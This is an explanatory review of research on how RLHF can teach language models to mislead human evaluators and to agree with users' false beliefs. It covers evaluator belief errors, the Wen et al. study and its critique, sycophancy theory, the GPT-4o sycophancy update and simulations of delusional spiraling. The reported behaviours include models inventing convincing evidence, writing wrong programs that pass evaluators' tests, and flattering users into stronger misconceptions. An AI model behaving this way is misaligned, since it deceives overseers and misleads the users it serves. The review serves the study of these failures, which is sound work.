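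The mistake can make the agent choose an action up to δ worse, and the agent may face the same choice repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can therefore cause a loss of at most 10 points. The proof assumes that each clip shows a single step, that labellers make no random errors, and that the trained policy follows every stated preference and can choose separately in every state.

The paper extends the bound to several errors by using the largest one, but errors about two actions in the same state can add up. Suppose the better action is worth 1 point and the labeller thinks it is worth 0.4, while the worse action is worth 0 and she thinks it is worth 0.6. She prefers the worse action and loses a full point each time, though each estimate is off by only 0.6. Doubling the bound would cover this loss.

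Simulations give some support to the idea that training works better when labellers have accurate beliefs about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues used preferences from simulated labellers to train an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. They varied how often the agent moved at random, and the labellers' assumption about this rate could be wrong. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.9 with labellers who assumed this and 1.7 with labellers who assumed a 30% rate. When half of its moves were random, the correct assumption again led to the highest return, −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labellers who expected no random moves. The correct assumption led to the highest return at three of the four rates tested. The exception was a rate of 10%, where the return was 1.5 with the correct assumption and 3.1 with labellers who wrongly expected no random moves.

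### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one on the same road. All the driving in these clips was legal, but a car that copied the faster drive imperfectly could hit someone or break the law.

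People who saw the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that, for one person picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

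Random assignment makes the results good evidence that the videos changed preferences. They are weaker evidence that the videos did so by changing beliefs about the car's ability, because a crash might make anyone more cautious for a while. The language model GPT-4 rated comments written after the videos as more negative about the car in the group that saw the crash, but people could have been describing what they had just watched. The analysis also excluded much of the data. Only 146 people passed the attention checks, and the researchers cut these to 46 per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. They did not train a car on the results.

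Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's known limits, such as an unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest collecting preferences in rounds and showing labellers the current agent's behaviour before each round. The first method requires labellers to understand what the limits mean for the clips they judge. The second shows labellers what the agent can do now, but the ideal belief depends on what it will be able to do after training.

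### Answers that became more convincing

A person with three minutes to check a long answer takes in only part of what the AI did, even if the whole answer is on the screen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on feedback from people under such time limits affects language models. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers.

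In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, then had three minutes per question to judge which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

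The programming task had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between human judges.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from chat preferences | Programming |
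|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' judgements were not much better than chance before RLHF, and in one setting they became worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the study paid evaluators more for correct judgements, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

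The original model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the students' first test.

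Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a detector that had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found that the reading task was much harder for the model than the paper suggests. During training, the model received only the start of each passage. According to GPT-4o, this part was not enough to determine the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument. It therefore couldn't check an argument against the text, and a model that couldn't find the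 answer could still gain reward by sounding plausible.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and asked it to reason before answering. With these changes, training raised correctness from 49% to 72%, whereas correctness had stayed around 50% in the original study.

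Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limits were part of the design, since real judges often can't check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the limits and calls its training setup standard. Chandna and colleagues consider the limits serious bugs that a developer would want to fix.

The critique also attributes the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose as correctness fell, entirely to the missing text, which its own experiment does not support. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept their other changes, correctness dropped to about chance and the pattern did not return, so the choice of model or the new instructions must matter too.

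Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. The reading results now show only that this can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to get the answer right, not that ordinary RLHF causes it. The programming results are less affected because most problem descriptions fitted, although the training code cut off roughly a third of them and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model without these limits, so how much of its effect would remain is unknown.

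The critique accepts that the incentive exists. Chandna and colleagues write that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly rewards misleading people, and that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. One form is sycophancy, which wins approval by agreeing with what the user already believes.

### Crediting what the evaluator believed

If developers knew that viewers took the robot hand's pose for a grasp, they could count the approval as a vote for grasping. Lang and Forré develop this idea. Since nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of events, they describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether the hand held the ball. What happened and what the evaluator believes happened can differ in their features, but the same rewards apply to both:

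true score = Σ (actual amount of each feature × its reward)

rating = Σ (believed amount of each feature × its reward)

Suppose an evaluator rates computer code and values working code at 4 points and a security flaw at −10. She misses the flaw in one working program and rates it 4. If she misses every flaw in the sample, her ratings contain no information about how she values flaws, so +10 per flaw fits them as well as −10. But if she notices a flaw in another working program and rates that program −6, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −10 and correct the first program's score from 4 to −6.

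In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the evaluator believed she saw. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. The evaluator can be wrong about individual programs, as she is here, as long as her beliefs are varied enough and the learner knows what they are. Prior knowledge of what she wants can make up for a lack of variety in her beliefs.

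A learner will rarely have an exact model of the evaluator's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré introduce a looser condition. One belief model *covers* another if, for every reward the second allows, the first allows a reward that gives the same true scores and ratings. A model that covers the evaluator's real one has at least as much ambiguity, but if it is complete, the learner can use it to recover her true scores without the real model.

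In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button when directly above it. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell an arrangement from its mirror image with top and bottom swapped. A reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in her ratings, so a learner that allows such rewards can't rule them out. But she doesn't care which way round the scene is. A learner that allows only rewards with the same symmetry has a complete model that covers hers, even though it distinguishes some arrangements that she treats as the same.

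For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained AI models to supply the features and the estimates of what the evaluator believes. They prove that such a model covers the evaluator's model if a linear formula translates its features into hers and its estimates into her beliefs. They have some hope that such formulas exist because of research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

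The paper is theoretical and leaves tests of the proposal to later work. Those tests would have to show that an AI model can predict which flaws an evaluator will miss when she is short of time. The learner also needs accurate information about what happened, since it can't correct the score of the flawed program unless it finds the flaw. A developer with a tool that finds flaws could instead show them to the evaluator and ask her to rate the program again, which works if she believes the warning.

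Lang and colleagues mention other options that avoid modelling the evaluator's beliefs. Developers could combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from evaluators who see everything. Evaluators could also question the AI about what they can't see, but that requires a reliable way to find out what the AI knows, a problem the researchers describe as unsolved.

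## Rewarding agreement over correction

Suppose the patient tells a chat assistant that she thinks some leftover antibiotics will cure her cold, and asks whether to take them. The assistant could agree and tell her how to take them, or explain that antibiotics don't act on viruses. If raters tend to choose the first answer, RLHF will train the assistant to agree more often. The raters can read both answers in full, whereas the empty robot hand was hidden from view. The false belief here is about whether antibiotics cure colds.

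### What counts as sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define sycophancy as siding with a view that the user has expressed or hinted at, even when the facts or good judgement are against it. To measure it, they take prompts in which the user's stance is false. A(x, y) is 1 if answer y endorses the stance in prompt x, and 0 if it doesn't. The sycophancy of a policy π is then

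S(π) = average of A(x, y), over prompts x with a false stance and the answers y that π gives

The user doesn't have to state the stance outright. Someone who asks why experts lie about climate change has implied one.

An assistant that tells everyone antibiotics cure colds is ignorant rather than sycophantic. The definition is meant to exclude such errors, but the formula alone can't, because an ignorant assistant that agrees with the patient also scores 1. Testers therefore also ask the question without suggesting an answer, to check that the assistant knows the correct one.

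Politeness doesn't affect the score. A kind correction, such as "I'm sorry you feel so rotten, but antibiotics won't help with a cold", scores 0, while a curt agreement, such as "yes, take them", scores 1. Some researchers define sycophancy more broadly, to include excessive praise and emotional validation.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters can push the scores of agreeing and correcting answers apart only by comparing one with the other. Shapira and colleagues call such a comparison a *mixed pair*. Let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the *mixed-pair bias* is

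B(x) = average of log(P / (1 − P)), over mixed pairs for prompt x

If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair, B is 1. If they choose it half the time, B is 0. The *mean reward gap* describes the reward model that results:

Δ(x) = average learned reward of agreeing answers − average learned reward of correcting answers

If there are unlimited comparisons and the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the two quantities are equal, because the fitted difference between two scores is the log-odds of the raters' choice.

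Agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still receive a lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for each ordinary answer and −3.89 for the absurd one. They average −0.02, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

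Real choices never fit the model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if

B(x) > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, a bias above 0.22 is enough. Raters who choose agreement 56% of the time in every pair would exceed that.

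The bias is towards whatever the user already believes. The same reward model can favour a response that tells one user a tax cut helped the economy and a response that tells another user it did harm. Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias.

### From a reward to different answers

If RLHF finds the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying close to the starting model, the new policy is

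π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the model before training, r is the learned reward, β is the optimisation pressure, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues derive the change in agreement from this formula:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to get more weight than the others, so training increases agreement in exactly those cases. Since an answer either agrees or doesn't, the theorem can also be written as

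change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the share of answers that agree before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β r) for agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the patient, all corrections score 0, all agreeing answers score Δ, and βΔ = 1. Then m₁ is e, or about 2.72, m₀ is 1, and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, to 54%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

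| Agreement before training | After, βΔ = 1 | After, βΔ = 3 | After, βΔ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 14% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 0.4% |

A model that almost never agrees barely shifts at βΔ = 1, because p(1 − p) is only about 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the first model. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model that is confident in its own knowledge is effectively unaffected. The third column shows that this protection has limits. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βΔ) whatever their starting value, so a large enough βΔ can make agreement common even in a model that rarely agreed before training.

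When the pressure is weak, the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × Δ. This gives 21 points for the example, close to the exact 24. The direction of the change then depends only on the sign of Δ, the mean reward gap. Weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is the *mean-gap condition*.

Strong optimization pressure can reverse the change in agreement, because a few very high scores come to dominate. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. Suppose one correction in ten scores 3. Corrections then average only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2, where the pressure is stronger, it falls to 7% because training heavily favors the few high-scoring corrections. A few flattering answers with very high scores could instead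 make strong pressure increase agreement.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, called *best-of-N*, the theorem becomes

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the best of four would agree unless all four were corrections, so agreement would rise from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If every correction outscored every agreeing answer, it would fall to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

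### Which prompts reward the error

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem when analysing it, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

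Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on the same team's prompts, in which the user either suggests an answer but says they are unsure, or challenges the assistant's answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers generated to support the user's stance had the higher average score.

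The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to new answers from a different language model. Where agreement had scored higher, increasing N made the selected answers more sycophantic. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, increasing N made the answers less sycophantic, so the same optimisation reinforced some errors and corrected others.

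An average over all prompts can hide this split. Suppose agreement starts at 30% everywhere, and βΔ is 1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Agreement rises to 54% in the first group and falls to 14% in the second. The average falls from 30% to 28%, which looks like a small improvement, but the model now confirms users' misconceptions nearly twice as often in the first group. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the second language model agreed more overall after reinforcement learning than before it, though that comparison involves only one pair of models.

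The best-of-N result is less surprising than it may seem, because the researchers used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to select the answers. The experiment tested whether a gap measured on answers written to specification would carry over to another model's ordinary answers, and it did.

The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The instruction to support the user may have produced more encouraging or confident answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone, so the reward models may have favoured those answers partly for their style. Some prompts also contain no error to correct, including some in which the user suggests the correct answer and one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour. All three reward models were small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters).

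Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, more strictly ruled out the possibility that a reward model simply could not identify the right answer. They kept only questions on which the model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Five reward models favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58%, so newer training helps some models much more than others.

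### Kind raters and mistaken raters

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters favour agreement. Raters may find it more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the misconception and choose the answer they think is true. Giving raters the facts about antibiotics would help those who share the misconception, but those who already know the facts need different instructions.

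Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

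In a second experiment, crowd workers compared two replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers were rating replies to someone else, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. This suggests that workers who chose the agreeing reply were mistaken, because if they had only wanted to spare the user's feelings, they would have had as much reason to do so over an obvious error. However, the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so it was much more persuasive than an ordinary one.

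The same experiment suggests that a reward model is more likely to score a correction above agreement if the correction includes an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

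Raters' preference for agreement also varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three datasets by how much each one agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters chose the answer that agreed more, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
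|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery.

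A reward model could come to favour false agreement even if no rater makes a mistake. Users are often right, and raters then correctly choose the answer that agrees with the user. The reward model might learn from these choices to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this possibility, because it assumes enough data to learn the right scores for every prompt separately.

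If mistaken raters are an important cause, it should matter whether people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward becomes more sycophantic when they do, but did not test this. An example with invented rater choices shows how large the effect could be. Suppose strangers rate the two answers about antibiotics, and the 42% who know the facts choose the correction while the other 58% choose agreement. The reward gap in favor of agreement is then about 0.3 points. If the raters are instead patients who have just said that antibiotics cure colds, and 90% of them choose agreement, the gap is 2.2 points. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% with the strangers' ratings and 79% with the patients' ratings.

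The three datasets don't settle whether the conjecture is true. Chatbot Arena's users voted on answers to their own questions, and they favoured agreement most strongly on false moral claims, as the conjecture predicts. Over all claims, though, their preference for agreement was slightly weaker than the crowd workers', and the datasets also differ in their questions and the models that answered them. A proper test would have both the people who asked the questions and strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

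### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in the weights of the two signals could be enough to make training favour agreement. Suppose the main signal gives agreement with an error 1 point less than a correction, while the thumbs ratings give it 2 points more. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have 20%, the combined gap is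 −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training favours correction. At 60% and 40%, the gap is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training favours agreement.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Most automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used thumbs ratings and users' preferences, which measure much the same kind of approval that the new reward did, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

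Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the episode fits the conjecture about users who rate answers to their own questions. But it is weak evidence for the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish measurements that separate their effects. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

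### Subtracting points for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward on prompts where the user's stance is false:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) A(x, y)

λ(x) = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

In the main example, m₁/m₀ is e. If β is 1, the penalty λ is 1 point, which cancels the extra reward for agreement and keeps the rate at 30%. If corrections already get more weight than agreement, λ is 0, so nothing changes.

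Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this formula produces is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because the penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, training still improves quality among both agreeing and non-agreeing answers. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agrees with 30% of false claims before training will still do so afterward unless the developers choose a larger λ.

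Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so developers would use one value for all prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not run the method themselves, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

To apply the penalty, developers have to know whether the user's claim is false. This is easy for quiz questions with known answers and much harder for everyday conversation. Without that knowledge, they could only penalise all agreement, including agreement with users who are right.

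Fein and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to remove the agreement bias from inside reward models. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from the rest, and deleted it before the model calculated a score. The same technique reduced biases about length and expressions of doubt, but it couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also reducing the reward for agreeing with right ones, or causing other problems.

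Developers also need a reliable way to detect agreement. An answer can support a claim by leaving information out, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree openly, 10% agree by implication, and a detector catches only the open kind. With βΔ = 1 and a penalty on detected answers that exactly cancels the gap, open agreement falls to 17%, but implied agreement rises from 10% to 23%. Total agreement rises from 30% to 40%, but a developer who relies on the detector sees only the fall in open agreement.

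Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the bias either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small model under rules for each of 20 values, and under opposite rules for comparison. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original rules and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they tested 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

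### When suppressing one bias brings out another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem with penalties. Features that a reward model wrongly favours, such as length, confidence and agreement, tend to occur together. If developers penalise one, training may push the model harder towards another. They call this effect *reward bias substitution*.

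Researchers penalised length while training a language model with 3 billion parameters. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

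The training experiment penalised length, not agreement, so it shows that a penalty can backfire but not that an agreement penalty does. Lamparth and colleagues did find a link between length and agreement in 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. An agreement penalty might therefore encourage longer answers. A length penalty might also encourage agreement, though sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

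Researchers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers, but training then leads the model to write answers unlike those in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the collection alone can reliably show whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or removed something useful. This is true even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in it. In the proof, the same reward and correction lead to different outcomes depending only on the model trained with them.

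The researchers recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting rewards or preferences, and none had all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature.

### How often recent models agree

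Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing. The newest were Claude 4.6 models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the strongest models available in December 2026. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, counting failures to challenge doubtful opinions and self-assessments as well as false factual claims. Because the messages put pressure on the models to agree, these rates don't show how often they agree inappropriately in everyday use.

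The 14 models agreed more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2% on average) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%).

Inappropriate agreement also rose when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

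Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had markedly improved between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

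## How confirmation makes a false belief stronger

When a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, she may take the agreement as evidence and become more confident that she is right. If developers then train on what she does or approves of next, her stronger belief can also shape the next version of the system.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that antibiotics cure colds, and a chatbot tells her five times that they do. She assumes that each confirmation is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each one doubles the odds she gives the claim, so her probability rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and finally 89%. But if the chatbot would have confirmed the claim whether or not it was true, the five confirmations contained no information, and her probability should still be 20%. She applied Bayes' rule correctly but was wrong to assume that the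 chatbot was more likely to confirm a true claim than a false one.

### A simulated conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations of this kind. In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
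2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as news headlines. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of the facts, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked a fact at random and reported it correctly.

An impartial reply is the kind the user assumes she is getting. A sycophantic reply is the one that would most strengthen her belief in the opinion she just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The chatbot never tries to persuade her of one particular side. The researchers varied π, the probability that any given reply is sycophantic.

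Each reply changes her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more replies against them than for them. Chandra and colleagues counted how many of 10,000 conversations at each level of π reached this point within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did, since the chance of misleading facts ever outnumbering accurate ones by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, where the chatbot ignores the facts and the user is as likely to end up on one side as the other.

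A user who is almost sure that vaccines are dangerous nearly always says so. Every sycophantic reply then strengthens her belief, while an impartial one weakens it 60% of the time. If each reply is sycophantic with probability π, the next reply has a 0.6 × (1 − π) chance of weakening her belief. When π is above 1/6, this chance is below half and her false belief tends to keep growing. At π = 0.8, only 12% of replies weaken it.

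Sycophantic replies in this model are often false, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones. It misled users too, but less often at every value of π above zero, because its errors didn't depend on the user's opinion.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from making things up, though it could still choose which of the two true facts to report. Users reached false certainty less often, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial level even at π = 0.1.

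In the simulation, the truthful chatbot has two facts to choose from. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point towards safety, which happens 36% of the time. So 64% of its sycophantic replies strengthen her false belief, compared with 40% of impartial replies. The chatbot never tells her anything false, but she treats a fact it selected to support her as if it were chosen at random. With ten facts, it would find nothing to support her only 0.6% of the time, so it could mislead her almost as reliably as a chatbot that makes things up.

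In another version of the simulation, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic it was. She started by treating every level of sycophancy, π, as equally likely, and estimated the true level from the replies. This greatly reduced the rate of false certainty, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. It declined at higher values because the chatbot agreed so constantly that the user could tell it was sycophantic.

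For example, suppose the user thinks half the replies are sycophantic. She would expect the chatbot to agree that vaccines are dangerous 80% of the time if they are (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 70% of the time if they aren't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Each agreeing reply then multiplies her odds by only 1.14, so she needs 35 of them instead of 12 to reach 99% confidence. To ignore agreement entirely, she would have to assume that every reply was sycophantic, and then she could learn nothing from the chatbot.

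If the warned user understands how the chatbot works, Bayes' rule also limits how often it can mislead her. Starting from 50%, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. This limit doesn't protect the unwarned user, because she is wrong about how the chatbot works. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small increases matter when a billion people use a product, since 0.1% of them is a million.

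Combining the two measures didn't remove the effect either. With a truthful chatbot and a warned user, the rate was significantly above the impartial level at π = 0.2 and higher. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, so they can't show how real people respond to a chatbot. The simulated user never asks a doctor or ends the conversation. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise if people are too. But a person who mostly ignores what chatbots say would be safer than the unwarned ideal user, who takes every reply as honest evidence. The right value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50–70%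 for leading models, but in more recent tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, every model's rate of inappropriate agreement was lower than that.

### Experiments with people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested whether selected evidence makes people more confident in a wrong answer. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked what rule the sequence followed. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then did so again after each of two new sequences from a chatbot.

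A participant might guess that the rule is three even numbers that go up by two, when the true rule is any three even numbers. A chatbot that tends to agree with her might offer 8-10-12, which fits both rules. Using even numbers up to 20, only 8 sequences fit her narrower rule, but 1,000 fit the true one, counting different orders and repeats. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under her rule as under the true one. A participant who assumes the chatbot did this will become much surer of her guess. But if the chatbot picked the sequence to match her guess, the sequence is not evidence for either rule. A sequence picked at random under the true rule would go up by two less than 1% of the time, so it would almost always show her that her guess was wrong.

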